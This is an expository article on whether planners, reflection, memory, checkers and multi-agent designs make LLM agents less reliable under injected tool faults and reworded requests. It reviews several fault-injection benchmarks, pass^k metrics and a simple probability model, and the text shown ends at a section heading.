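# Do added components make LLM agents less reliable under stress?

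## Agents, added components and what counts as reliability

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) works on a task in steps, calling tools and reading what they return. A tool is any function that ordinary code can run, such as a flight search, a database query or a shell command. The model only produces text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. The harness is the code that builds the prompts, runs the tools, keeps track of state and loops until the task ends. Engineers also call this code and its prompts the agent's scaffold or architecture.

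A harness can be a single short loop, or it can also include a planner, a step in which the model criticises its own work, a store of past experience, a checker or more agents. Developers add these components because they expect more tasks to succeed. The components may or may not still help when a tool times out, a message goes missing or a user words a request badly. Finding out requires knowing what each component adds to a run and how to count failures.

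### One booking, call by call

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), a benchmark that tests agents under simulated faults, includes this task: "Book the cheapest flight from LON to PAR on 2026-01-05 for Bob." The database holds two flights for that day, BA-200 at 500 and AA-500 at 300. The agent has tools to search for flights, hold a seat, confirm a booking and return the itinerary. When the run ends, a few lines of code inspect the database. The run succeeds if AA-500 has a confirmed reservation in Bob's name, regardless of the steps the agent took.

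The basic loop comes from Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct* (short for reasoning and acting). The model alternates a thought, a tool call and a reading of the result. On Bob's task a clean run might go like this:

1. The model reads the request and the tool descriptions, writes a thought to the effect that it needs the fares, and produces a call to the search tool. The harness intercepts the call, runs the search and appends the two flights to the text that the model will read next.
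2. The model compares 500 with 300 and calls the hold tool on AA-500.
3. The model reads that the hold worked and confirms the booking for Bob.
4. The model reads the confirmation and writes its answer to the user.

That makes four model calls and three tool calls. (Real runs tend to be longer: Gupta's ReAct agent averaged 5.4 tool calls on travel tasks.)

A thought changes nothing at the airline and only lengthens the context, the text on which the next step depends. Yao and colleagues write this as $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, where $c_t$ is the context at step $t$ and $\hat{a}_t$ is the new thought. Error messages are added to the same context, so if the hold tool times out in step 2, the model reads that in step 3 and can call the tool again or run a new search. Handling exceptions was one of the uses Yao and colleagues intended for thoughts. Even the plain loop therefore has a way to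 recover from faults, but it isn't a sturdy baseline. Yao and colleagues saw it get stuck repeating the same thought and action, or lose its line of reasoning after an unhelpful search result, and *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports that changes as small as synonyms in the example prompts can disrupt it.

### What each component adds to the booking

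Suppose the loop books BA-200 because it came first in the list. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) designed an agent that learns from such a failure and tries again. An Actor, which can be a ReAct loop, makes the attempt, and an Evaluator scores it. A Self-Reflection model reads the attempt and the score and writes a critique, such as "I took the first fare without comparing prices." The harness stores the critique, resets the environment and starts the Actor again with the critique in its prompt. It keeps between one and three critiques. For Bob, this adds an evaluation, a critique and a second booking run, so four model calls become nine, or ten if the Evaluator is also a model.

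Reflexion's reset is hard to carry over to real tasks. Shinn and colleagues tested the design on text games, coding problems and trivia questions, which can all be restarted without consequence, but an airline that has sold Bob a seat on BA-200 can't simply start again. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) ruled out self-reflection in *τ-bench*, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, because they considered it unrealistic when a real agent gets one chance to serve the user. Some later agents keep the name but reflect during the run, such as the one in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), which evaluates after every action and holds at most three reflections. "Reflexion" in a table of results can therefore mean either a fresh start with advice or a pause for criticism with a half-finished booking still in place.

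In the original paper, Shinn and colleagues tried a hand-written rule as the Evaluator for the text games. The rule triggers reflection if the agent has repeated an action and received the same response more than three times, or has taken more than 30 actions. An agent that keeps calling a booking service that is down would trigger it. The agent would then look for a mistake in its own conduct, even though the service was at fault. That could be harmless, or it could steer the next attempt away from the right tool.

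A planner changes the order of work. In Xu, Peng and colleagues' *ReWOO* (2023), an early plan-and-execute architecture, one model call writes the full list of tool calls before any of them runs, with a placeholder for each result. For Bob, E1 is the output of the search, E2 is a model's answer to "which flight in E1 costs least?", E3 is the result of holding that flight, and E4 is the result of confirming the hold. Worker code fills in the placeholders, and a last model call, the Solver, turns the plan and the results into an answer. This takes three model calls, while the loop takes four. The difference grows on longer tasks, because a ReAct loop sends its whole history back to the model at every step. The planner adds one stored item, the plan, and two handovers, from Planner to workers and from workers to Solver.

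If the search times out, E1 contains an error message and the rest of the plan still uses it. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) points out that a one-shot plan assumes that tools always succeed. It recommends another model call after each step to decide whether to continue, replan or stop. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also rewrites the plan after every step. With three tool steps, Bob's booking then takes seven model calls: one plan, three actions and three revisions. The agent can now react to surprises, as the plain loop already could, but it no longer saves model calls.

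*Osprey* (2025), a framework for running scientific control systems, gives a good reason to plan. A person can read a complete plan and reject it before anything irreversible happens, whereas in a reactive loop an early mistake can spread unchecked. This benefit depends largely on whether the harness enforces the plan. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) separates agents whose code follows the plan from agents that merely have it in the prompt of an ordinary ReAct loop. The second kind nominally have a planner but may behave like a loop with a longer prompt.

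Memory, as *From Storage to Experience* (2026) uses the term, is a store outside the model from which the harness retrieves items into the current context. Unlike a longer context window, it outlives the session, and the agent can search it selectively and delete from it (*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, 2026). For example, Bob's agent might retrieve a note that this airline requires a payment method before it will confirm. Using memory adds at least one lookup before acting and one write afterwards. *Memorix* (2026) counts extra rounds that agents used to fetch memory, in some tasks without ever getting the relevant history. Memory also lets a fault outlast the run in which it occurred. If the hold tool fails on Monday and the agent records that holds don't work, the agent starts Friday's run with a false belief and can write that belief back to memory. *How Memory Management Impacts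 LLM Agents* (2025) describes how wrong records persist in this way, and *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes the same problem with wrong rules that an agent infers from its records.

A checker inspects a plan, a call or a result and can send it back. The Evaluator in Reflexion is one. *AssetOpsBench* (2025), a benchmark for industrial maintenance, describes another, a Reviewer that must approve the plan before anyone acts on it. For Bob, a checker could sit in front of the confirm tool and compare the held flight with the search results. Written as code it costs no model call. Written as a prompt it costs one, and it can err in both directions, by approving BA-200 or by rejecting AA-500 and sending the agent round again. (The benchmark's own inspection of the database is no checker in this sense, since the agent never learns its verdict.)

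Finally, the developer can split the work so that one agent searches and sends the fare in a message to a second agent, which books. This is a multi-agent system, and its topology is the pattern of which agents send messages to which. AssetOpsBench's version has a Planner, the Reviewer, an Orchestrator that hands out tasks, the worker agents and a module that merges their replies, so a request goes through several handovers before the user sees a reply. The designer must also choose which agents have memory and whether they share it. *PEAR* (2025), a benchmark for pairs of planner and executor, distinguishes separate memories, a shared memory, memory for the planner only, and no memory. If the message "AA-500, 300" gets lost or loses its last line, the booking agent lacks information that a single loop would already have in context.

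### Counting successes over repeated runs

The usual score is pass@1, the success rate for a single run, averaged over tasks. It doesn't measure whether a user who repeats a request will get the same result. To measure that, Yao, Shinn and colleagues proposed pass^k ("pass hat k") in *τ-bench*, the probability that all of $k$ runs of the same task succeed, averaged over tasks. *CAST* (2026), a method for training tool-calling agents, still reports it. By contrast, pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. It suits a programmer who can test ten candidate solutions and keep one, but not a user booking flights, who can't discard extra bookings so easily.

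If each run succeeds with probability 0.9 and the runs are independent, two in a row succeed with probability $0.9^2 = 0.81$ and eight in a row with $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. From $n$ recorded runs of a task with $c$ successes, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain no failure. Nine successes in ten give 36/45 = 0.80 for $k = 2$, but 9/45 = 0.20 for $k = 8$, a long way from 0.43. Ten runs of one task say very little about eight-run reliability; only the average over many tasks steadies the figure.

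Raising the average score to the kth power gives a poor estimate of pass^k in practice. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded in 61.2% of retail runs in *τ-bench*. The eighth power of that is about 2%, but the measured pass^8 was just under 25%. Differences between tasks can account for most of such a gap. If an agent always succeeds at nine of ten tasks and always fails the tenth, pass@1 and pass^8 are both 90%.

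Runs of a single task may also not be independent. They share any ambiguities in the task's wording and any blind spots in the model. If the airline's service is down for ten minutes, every attempt during that time fails. One run can use up a request quota that the next one needs, and an agent with memory can carry a mistake into later runs. Gupta also warns of coupling between runs. Failures then tend to cluster, so raising the single-run success rate to the power k usually underestimates pass^k.

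*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) goes further and separates reliability from accuracy altogether. It divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how bad its failures are). It measures the consistency of outcomes by averaging $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$ over tasks, where $\hat{p}$ is the success rate on a task. An agent that fails every task on every run therefore gets a perfect score of 1, whereas a high pass^k requires consistent success.

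### The reliability cost of a component

Call a run with no fault and no awkward wording clean, and a run with either of them stressed. The reliability cost of a component is the extra success that the complex agent loses under stress, compared with the simple one:

$$(\text{complex}_{\text{clean}} - \text{complex}_{\text{stressed}}) - (\text{simple}_{\text{clean}} - \text{simple}_{\text{stressed}}).$$

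Some invented figures, in per cent of runs that succeed:

| Agent | Clean | Stressed | Fall in points | Stressed ÷ clean | Reliability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 60 | 48 | 12 | 0.80 | – |
| With planner | 80 | 66 | 14 | 0.83 | +2 |
| With reflection | 64 | 46 | 18 | 0.72 | +6 |
| With checker | 56 | 50 | 6 | 0.89 | −6 |

People often confuse three questions: whether a component raises success on clean runs, whether it raises success under stress, and whether it changes the size of the fall between the two. Rearranged, the formula for reliability cost is the gain on clean runs minus the gain on stressed runs. The planner has a positive cost (20 − 18 = 2) even though it raises both scores, and it is still the better choice for a flaky network, at 66 against 48. Reflection helps on clean runs and hurts on stressed ones, while the checker does the reverse. A simple agent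 called "more robust" because its score falls less may therefore still have the lower score under stress, which is the score users would experience.

The planner's success rate falls further than the plain loop's under stress, by 14 percentage points against 12, but the planner keeps a larger share of its clean successes, 83% against 80%. Rabanser and colleagues use such a ratio, capped at 1, while Gupta reports falls in percentage points. Both measures are valid, but they can rank agents differently. Suppose stress ruins one in five otherwise successful runs for both agents. The plain loop would go from 60% to 48% and the planner from 80% to 64%. Their ratios would be the same, but the planner would fall 4 points further simply because it had more successes to lose. Capping the ratio also hides any improvement under stress. If a study reports all four success rates, readers can calculate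 both measures.

The study also has to be fairly large, because the reliability cost is calculated from four measured rates and each one adds error. With 100 independent runs per cell and success near 70%, each rate has a standard error of about 4.6 points and the reliability cost has one of about 9, which is too large to detect a true cost of 2 points. Running the same tasks in all four cells reduces the error somewhat, but rarely enough to make up for a small sample.

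### Why the sign is hard to guess

Added components might make an agent less reliable because they create more chances for failure. If every call can fail, an agent that makes seven calls will, on average, meet more failures than one that makes four. Each handover can lose a fare or a name, and each stored note can preserve an error. Gupta argues that the failure modes complexity introduces outweigh its benefits.

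On the other hand, several of these components exist because the plain loop fails. A replanner is meant to respond when a tool returns an error, and a checker is meant to catch a wrong booking before it becomes final. An agent that makes more calls may meet more faults but still succeed more often if it recovers from them. *τ-bench* sets self-reflection aside, but it interprets the poor scores of simple agents as a sign that agents need more sophisticated architectures.

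Whether an added component improves reliability depends largely on the information it receives. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that Reflexion relies on the model's ability to judge its own work and comes with no guarantee of success. A timeout is easy to detect, so almost any retry or replanning step can respond to it. But if the search returns a truncated list with AA-500 missing and no error message, the loop books BA-200, and a checker that compares the booking with the same list approves it. A checker that ran a fresh search might catch the mistake, but it would add another call that can also fail.

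## How benchmarks create tool failures, timeouts and noisy inputs

Tools in a test environment rarely fail on their own, so measuring a loss of reliability requires breaking them on purpose, which engineers call fault injection. Engineers did this to hardware and ordinary software long before LLM agents existed, and Netflix did it to its own production systems to see whether they would keep working. The injector's design matters a lot when comparing architectures because it determines whether a retry works, whether the agent can tell that something went wrong, and whether an agent that makes more calls also encounters more faults.

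### A random draw at every tool call

Gupta's *ReliabilityBench* puts a wrapper around every tool. Each time the agent calls one, the wrapper draws a random number, and on the medium setting 17.5% of calls get a fault. For some faults the wrapper returns an error message and never runs the tool. For others it runs the tool and alters the result on the way back. The medium setting mixes five faults:

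| Fault | Share of faults | Share of all calls | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 25% | 4.4% | an error message |
| Rate limit | 25% | 4.4% | an error message about too many requests |
| Partial response | 20% | 3.5% | a result with part of it missing |
| Schema drift | 15% | 2.6% | a result in a changed format |
| Stale data | 15% | 2.6% | an out-of-date result |

(Gupta's paper is inconsistent about partial responses. Its list of fault types would make them error messages, while its results treat them as altered data, which fits the name better.)

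Gupta also defines a light setting, with faults on 7.5% of calls, and a heavy setting, with faults on 27.5%. The heavy setting includes account suspensions that retrying cannot clear. The experiments used only the medium setting and a fault-free one.

The algorithm draws faults independently for each call, so a retry has an 82.5% chance of returning without a fault. It doesn't simulate sustained outages, such as a service that is down for ten minutes. After a rate limit, an agent that retries immediately is as likely to succeed as one that waits. As described in the paper, timeouts and rate limits differ only in the text of the message.

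That makes one of Gupta's findings hard to interpret. Agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs where every fault was a timeout, but in 93.75% of runs where every fault was a rate limit. Gupta suggests that agents struggle to back off and retry. Each figure comes from only 80 runs, however, and a gap of 79 successes to 75 is weak evidence of any real difference. If there is one, the wording of the error probably causes it. Gupta saw agents abandon tasks after a rate-limit message when they could have called the tool again.

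The error faults are also easier to recover from than real ones. Suppose Bob's agent calls the confirm tool and gets a timeout. In *ReliabilityBench* the tool never ran, so calling it again is always safe. With a real airline, the booking may have gone through and only the reply got lost. A second call could then buy a second seat, so the agent should look up the itinerary first. The benchmark's final check wouldn't catch a duplicate booking, since it only looks for a confirmed reservation on AA-500 in Bob's name. The benchmark therefore favours any component whose main effect is to make the agent retry more.

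### A wrapper that does its own retrying

Rabanser and colleagues used a slightly higher fault rate, 20% of calls, and a different mix of faults. Timeouts make up 30% of the faults, HTTP 500 errors (a server's generic message for an internal failure) 25%, rate limits 20% and network errors 15%. The rest are truncated data (5%), malformed responses (3%) and empty responses (2%), so about 90% of the faults come with a clear error.

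The 20% is misleading, though. Rabanser and colleagues write that the agent may retry a failed operation up to three times, but in their pseudocode the wrapper does the retrying. Once it has drawn a fault, it makes three attempts, which succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent sees the fault only if all three fail:

$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021.$$

If the code that ran matches the pseudocode, agents saw a fault on about 2% of their calls, roughly an eighth of Gupta's rate. An agent making ten calls would have a 19% chance of seeing at least one fault, compared with 85% under Gupta's medium setting.

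Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web browsing and file handling, and on 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench* that earlier researchers had checked for errors. They measured fault robustness as accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1.

Most models scored near the maximum. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists a ratio for each agent, ranging from 0.81 to 1.00 with an average of 0.97. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that models handle genuine technical failures gracefully. However, so few faults got through that even an agent that handled them badly could score well.

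Eight of the 15 agents have a ratio of exactly 1.00, including the three least accurate, which solve between 17% and 28% of tasks. The weakest agents are unlikely to be among the best at handling faults. Some of them probably did slightly better in the faulted runs than in the clean ones by chance, and the cap at 1 hid the difference. Without the cap, readers could see from a ratio of, say, 1.2 how far chance can move the figure, and that a 0.88 elsewhere in the column may also be due to chance.

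The study also used a single architecture for each benchmark, so it compares models and can't show the effect of adding a component. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that other architectures could have quite different reliability profiles.

### Rewording the request

When a benchmark rewords a request to create noisy input, it still needs a correct outcome to check against. Software testers avoid writing a new answer key through metamorphic testing, in which they change the input in a way that should leave the outcome the same and then check that it does. Gupta applies this method to the end state, using the same database check to score the result however the request is worded.

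Gupta's light rewordings swap in synonyms, change date formats and reorder the constraints. The medium ones paraphrase freely and add irrelevant details and corrections partway through the request. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the main model in the study, succeeded in 96.9% of runs with the original wording and 88.1% with medium rewordings. Each figure covers 160 runs, pooled across two architectures and both fault settings, so the drop amounts to 14 extra failures. GPT-4o's success rate fell from 95.0% to 88.8%. On these tasks, medium rewordings lowered the success rate more than any single type of fault did in Gupta's separate tests.

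Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five versions of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. One version of a GAIA-style question reads "need the population of the capital city where eiffel tower is... latest census pls". They measured the effect with the same capped ratio, which ranges from 0.76 to 0.96 in the Princeton University tracker and averages 0.86. It is lower than the ratio for faults for all 15 agents.

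Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that models cope with technical failures but have trouble with reworded requests. Part of the explanation may be how often agents face each problem. Every run in the reworded condition starts from a reworded request, but in many runs in the fault condition the agent probably never encountered a fault. The two ratios therefore can't be compared as if both conditions were equally stressful.

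The drops were larger on GAIA than on τ-bench, and Rabanser and colleagues offer a plausible reason. An airline request leads to a narrow set of valid tool calls however the customer words it. On an open web task, a slightly different reading of the request can start the agent on a different search, and its later steps build on that search.

A rewording can also change the task by accident. Another sample version from Rabanser and colleagues first asks whether the Eiffel Tower is in France and then asks for the population of Paris, which does two of the agent's steps for it. A version that dropped a date would instead make a good agent fail. Rabanser and colleagues generate the versions once and store them, so every agent at least gets the same ones.

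They also changed the format of the tools, for example by renaming "flight_number" to "flightNumber" and turning 14:00:00 into 2:00 PM. For most agents, this did less harm than rewording, with ratios between 0.82 and 1.00.

### Faults that last

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built an injector that sits on this connection as a proxy. The agent treats it as the tool server, and the server treats it as the agent, so neither needs any changes. Their MCP-Injector has six fault operators:

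| Operator | Effect |
|---|---|
| Minor mistake | changes characters in about 8% of the words in a result |
| Incorrect output | replaces about 35% of the words with random values of the same type |
| Invalid output | returns the wrong type of data |
| Explicit error | returns an error message without contacting the server |
| Delayed response | adds a 30-second wait |
| Silent drop | never answers |

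The delay is 30 seconds, half the connection's timeout, so that a slow tool can be distinguished from one that never responds. Calls chosen for an explicit error or a silent drop never reach the server, so this injector also doesn't simulate a booking that succeeds but whose confirmation is lost.

Its main addition is fault persistence. A permanent fault affects every later call that matches it, while a transient fault affects only one call. An intermittent fault lasts about four calls on average and has at most a 10% chance of affecting each one.

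Permanent and transient faults test different skills. If the hold tool fails once, Bob's agent should call it again, because giving up would lose a booking it could have made. If the tool is down for good, every retry wastes time and money, and the agent should look for another route or tell Bob that it can't book. The first error message may be the same in both cases. A component that encourages retrying will therefore do well in Gupta's benchmark but be useless in a lasting outage. The opposite could be true of a component that detects repeated failure and stops.

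The agents that Iannillo and colleagues examined rarely made this distinction. In the traces they describe, agents treated every failure as temporary and retried with slightly different parameters. One agent went through four rounds of planning to fix what it treated as a formatting error in its requests, but the tool was never going to work.

Almost all the faults in the experiment were permanent. Iannillo and colleagues based the mix of fault types on public reports of problems with MCP tools, so 91% of the draws were permanent. The injector makes its first draw at the first tool call, and a permanent fault then applies to all tools for the rest of the run. Only nine of the 1,905 faults that fired were transient or intermittent. In a typical faulted run, every tool was therefore broken from the first call to the last, and switching tools couldn't help.

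An LLM judge scored each run out of 10, and the average score for task completion fell from 8.08 without faults to 3.23 with them. Yet 88% to 97% of runs still counted as completed, depending on the agent and model, because a run only had to end without a crash or timeout.

The judge's scores can also be misleading during a total outage. One agent calculated unit conversions from memory without calling any tool, and the judge gave it 9.8 for fulfilling the task. Another told the user that the map search was unavailable and offered to try a different approach. It got zero on every measure, although its answer may have been the best available with the tools down. This kind of scoring will make an architecture that tends to guess look more robust than one that tends to report the problem.

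### Faults without an error message

Tool faults can be explicit, like a timeout, or silent, like a flight list that is missing the cheapest fare but looks normal to the agent. *OCCUBENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the two kinds separately. It has 382 professional tasks, such as emergency triage and train dispatch, for which no public test system exists. An LLM simulates the system instead, receiving the agent's tool call and writing a result like the one that real software might return.

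To inject faults, Hu and colleagues add instructions to this simulator's prompt. In the explicit condition it returns timeouts, HTTP 500 errors and similar messages. In the silent condition it leaves out fields, cuts a list down to its first one or two items, or returns blank or outdated values. The default is two fault events per task, each lasting for two consecutive calls. That makes about four calls out of the 16 that an average task takes. All of the faults are transient, so asking again later brings the correct result. The completion rates, in per cent, include these:

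| Model | Clean | Explicit | Silent | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine models | 67.5 | 62.6 | 53.4 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 79.6 | 75.9 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.3 | 73.3 | 63.1 | 65.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 68.1 | 53.9 | 63.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64.1 | 50.0 | 40.6 | 40.1 |

Explicit errors lowered the average model's success rate by 4.9 points, and silent faults lowered it by 14.1. All nine models did worse with silent faults than with explicit errors. With 382 tasks, each rate has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the 17.6-point fall for Claude Opus 4.6 is much larger than chance would explain, but the one-point rise for Gemini 3.1 Pro under explicit errors is within sampling error.

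Hu and colleagues' further claim that silent faults are harder than mixed ones is much less certain. The averages differ by one point, and five of the nine models did worse with mixed faults.

Agents completed fewer tasks when there were more faults. In the mixed-fault tests, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 71.5% of tasks with one fault event and 60.2% with four.

In Gupta's benchmark, by contrast, partial responses seemed almost harmless, with 78 successes in 80 runs. The tasks are short and the databases tiny. Cutting a list of two flights to one matters only if the cheaper flight is removed.

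The simulator in *OCCUBENCH* may not always follow its instructions. When Hu and colleagues repeated the clean tests for eight agents with GPT-5.2 as the simulator, the average completion rate dropped from about 68% to 29%. In one task, GPT-5.2 introduced a silent fault into a supposedly clean run by leaving the right specialist off a staff list, so the agent gave the job to the only person it could see and failed. The default simulator, a Gemini model, seems far better, but if it occasionally makes similar errors, the clean scores already include some stress. A prompt also can't guarantee exactly two fault events per run.

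Even so, the gap between explicit and silent faults is large enough to matter for replanners and reflection steps, which respond most easily to an error message. About nine in ten of Rabanser and colleagues' faults come with an error message, compared with around half of Gupta's. A benchmark made up mostly of timeouts therefore tests these components under the conditions that suit them best.

### Where the fault enters

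The table shows how differently the four injectors work. The figures for faults are those that reach the agent.

| Study | Where the fault enters | How many faults | Does a retry help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta | wrapper around each tool | 17.5% of calls | yes, 82.5% of the time |
| Rabanser and colleagues | wrapper with its own retries | about 2% of calls | yes, about 98% of the time |
| Iannillo and colleagues | proxy between agent and tool server | usually every call | almost never |
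| Hu and colleagues | prompt of the simulated system | two events of two calls each | yes, once the event is over |

The point where faults are injected matters most when the component under test is error-handling code. Suppose a developer adds code that catches a timeout and calls the tool again before the model receives an error. If the injector sits between the tool and this code, the code can absorb most of the faults. If it sits between the code and the model, the faults bypass the code, which then appears useless. Rabanser and colleagues' wrapper contains this kind of retry code, so every agent tested with it has the component by default.

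A proxy avoids some of this because it sits outside the agent program and treats all programs alike. WAREX, a tool for testing agents that operate websites, applies the same idea to the network traffic between the browser and the site, so the agent encounters faults such as a page that doesn't load.

In *ANI-Gamut*, Bracciale, Loreti and colleagues (2026) vary the interface through which agents configure computer networks. At one end is a raw command shell. At the other, the agent submits a structured request for a service, and ordinary code carries it out, validates the result and undoes the change if something is wrong. The model, the request given to the agent and the agent's view of the network stay the same, and every interface acts on one shared emulated network.

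Each interface has its own adapter, the code that translates the agent's actions into changes on the network. Injecting faults in the adapters would skew the comparison, because a fault in the shell's adapter would spoil a single command, while a fault in the other adapter could spoil an entire service request and might also bypass the validation and rollback code being tested. A fault in the shared network below affects both interfaces in the same way, and each has to handle it with whatever mechanisms it has.

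In a pilot on one live configuration task, the agent with the raw shell failed on all six seeds (starting values for the random number generator), while the agent with structured requests succeeded on all six at about a tenth of the cost. Bracciale and colleagues report a p-value of 0.031, the lowest a two-sided test on six pairs can give. The sample is tiny, but the agent with more code around its model did far better, and that code adds no model calls.

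### Conditions for a fair comparison of architectures

The simple and complex architectures should run the same tasks with the same model, time limits and rewordings. Each should also run the tasks without stress, so that every stressed run can be compared with a clean one.

The two agents should also share random seeds, but the same seed doesn't always produce the same faults. In MCP-Injector, faults depend on both the seed and the agent's previous tool calls. If a fault is permanent and starts at the first call, the same seed gives both agents the same problem. If each call gets a new random draw, the agents soon face different faults. For example, if the plain loop's second call holds a seat while the planner's repeats the search, the same random number causes a failed hold in one run and a failed search in the other. One remedy is to tie each draw to the action, so that the first attempt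 to hold AA-500 fails for both agents or for neither.

The rule for how many faults a run gets can also bias the comparison. Suppose a checker runs one extra search before Bob's booking. Under Gupta's rule, that call adds another 17.5% chance of a fault. Under Hu and colleagues' rule, the run has two fault events with or without the checker. In most of Iannillo and colleagues' faulted runs, everything was broken whether or not there was a checker. The same checker could therefore look harmful in the first test and neutral in the other two. A fault rate per call is probably closest to an unreliable network, and a lasting fault is probably closest to an outage.

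For this reason, a study should log how many faults each run encountered. Gupta's count includes only explicit errors, not altered results, so it misses about half of the faults on the medium setting. MCP-Injector logs every fault that fires. In its log, one of the three agent designs averaged 8.6 faults per run and the other two only about two, mainly because the first made more calls. Of the 450 runs in the fault condition, 55 encountered no faults. Excluding those runs increases the drop in the completion score from 60% to 67%.

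These logs help explain a result, but evaluators shouldn't use them to discount failures. If a planner fails more often because it makes more calls and so encounters more faults, those failures still affect its users. Success per fault encountered measures how well the agent recovers, which is a separate property.

Finally, the study needs a control in which the injector passes everything through unchanged. Iannillo and colleagues ran every task this way and again without the injecting proxy. None of their 18 comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests, and the proxy added an estimated 0.1 to 0.5 seconds per call. However, a plan-and-execute agent with the smaller of their two models scored 0.27 to 0.45 points lower with the idle proxy, and they can't rule out a slight real effect. That difference is small beside a fall of nearly five points, but it affected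 one architecture more than the others, and a study that compared faulted runs only to runs without the proxy would have counted it as part of that architecture's loss of reliability.

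## What probability theory predicts when a component is added

A small probability model estimates how much an agent's recovery must improve to offset the faults that extra calls add. A few of the model's values are measured, and the rest are illustrative.

Suppose a run makes $m$ tool calls when nothing goes wrong. Each call has a probability $q$ of a fault, and each fault has a probability $u$ of going unrecovered and spoiling the run. If $s_0$ is the success rate on clean runs and faults strike independently, success under stress is about

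$$s = s_0(1 - qu)^m.$$

The term in brackets is the chance that one call doesn't spoil the run, and the run succeeds only if none of the $m$ calls spoils it. A new component can change $s_0$, $m$ and $u$, but not the network's reliability, so $q$ stays the same.

### Exposure and recovery

At Gupta's medium setting, $q = 0.175$. The probability of at least one fault is 32% for a two-call task, such as a simple calendar booking, 62% for five calls ($1 - 0.825^5$), and 79% for eight.

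Suppose the plain loop makes five calls and recovers from 80% of faults, so $u = 0.2$. (Gupta measured 81% for the ReAct agent, counting only faults that came with an error message.) Under stress, the loop keeps $0.965^5$, or 83.7%, of its clean successes. If an added component raises the count to eight calls and leaves recovery at 80%, the agent keeps 75.2%.

The component breaks even when $(1 - 0.175u)^8 = 0.965^5$, which gives $u \approx 0.126$, so recovery must rise from 80% to about 87%. When $qu$ is small, the two agents approximately break even if $m \times u$ is the same for both, and here $5 \times 0.2 = 8 \times 0.125$.

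The component could also offset the loss by helping the agent solve more tasks. If the plain loop succeeds in 80% of clean runs and the component doesn't improve recovery, the eight-call agent needs to succeed in 89% of clean runs to match the loop under stress. At 85%, it would beat the loop on an ordinary benchmark but succeed in only about 64% of runs on a flaky network, compared with about 67% for the loop.

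Only calls that can fail count towards $m$. Gupta injects faults into tools, so a reflection step that writes a critique without triggering another tool call does not increase $m$ in that setup. In deployment, model calls can fail too, so the call that writes the critique also counts.

### Retrying a failed call

The simplest component is a line of code that calls a failed tool again. If faults are independent, a call and its retry both fail with probability $0.175^2$, so one retry cuts the failure rate per call from 17.5% to 3.1%. The retry adds little exposure to faults because the code makes the second call only when the first has failed.

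In the model, one blind retry gives $u = 0.175$, or 82.5% recovery. This is close to the 81% that Gupta measured for the ReAct agent, which suggests that the agent's recoveries needed little more than calling the tool again.

The 3.1% also depends on the code detecting every fault, but roughly half of Gupta's faults produce no error and so would never trigger a retry.

If the fault is permanent, the failure rate stays at 17.5%. With the fault mix that Iannillo and colleagues used, which is 91% permanent, and treating the rest as independent, one retry lowers the rate only to

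$$0.175 \times (0.91 + 0.09 \times 0.175) \approx 16.2\%.$$

Iannillo and colleagues acknowledge that the bug reports behind this mix over-represent lasting faults, because people report problems they can reproduce. The figure for a typical network is probably between 3.1% and 16.2%. Intermittent faults complicate the calculation further because they come in bursts. An immediate retry is likely to fall in the same burst, so it helps to wait before retrying.

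The retry calculation also leaves out the risk of a duplicate booking when a call goes through but times out. Ordinary software prevents duplicates by attaching a key to each request so the server can discard repeats. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that an agent's model writes the request afresh each time, so a key derived from the first version may not match the second. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes a wrapper that checks whether the action took effect before retrying. This adds less than one call on average to a five-call run at Gupta's fault rate, though the check can also fail.

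Retrying a whole task is harder to model than retrying a call. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, looks at a coding agent called Verdent, which solved 76.1% of a set of real software issues at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. If attempts were independent, three of them would solve $1 - 0.239^3$, or 98.6%. Yang's explanation is that the failed attempt stays in the context and contaminates the next one. The proposed formula is

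$$P(\text{success within } K \text{ attempts}) = p_0 + (1-p_0)\left[1-(1-p_1)^{K-1}\right],$$

where $p_0$ is the success rate of the first attempt and $p_1$ that of each later one. It fits Verdent's result if $p_1$ is 11.3%.

The fit is not evidence for contamination, however, because Yang chose the one free parameter to match a single figure. A simpler explanation is that the issues left over after a first failure are the hard ones. Yang's comparison with USEagent, a coding agent that started each attempt afresh, supports this. The independence assumption still predicted a success rate of 86.7% within five attempts, but the actual rate was 49.5%. Yang estimates that clearing the context would let Verdent solve 21% more issues, but this assumes that contamination accounts for the entire gap. Under either explanation, a second attempt at a failed task is much less likely to succeed than the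 first.

### A checker that can itself fail

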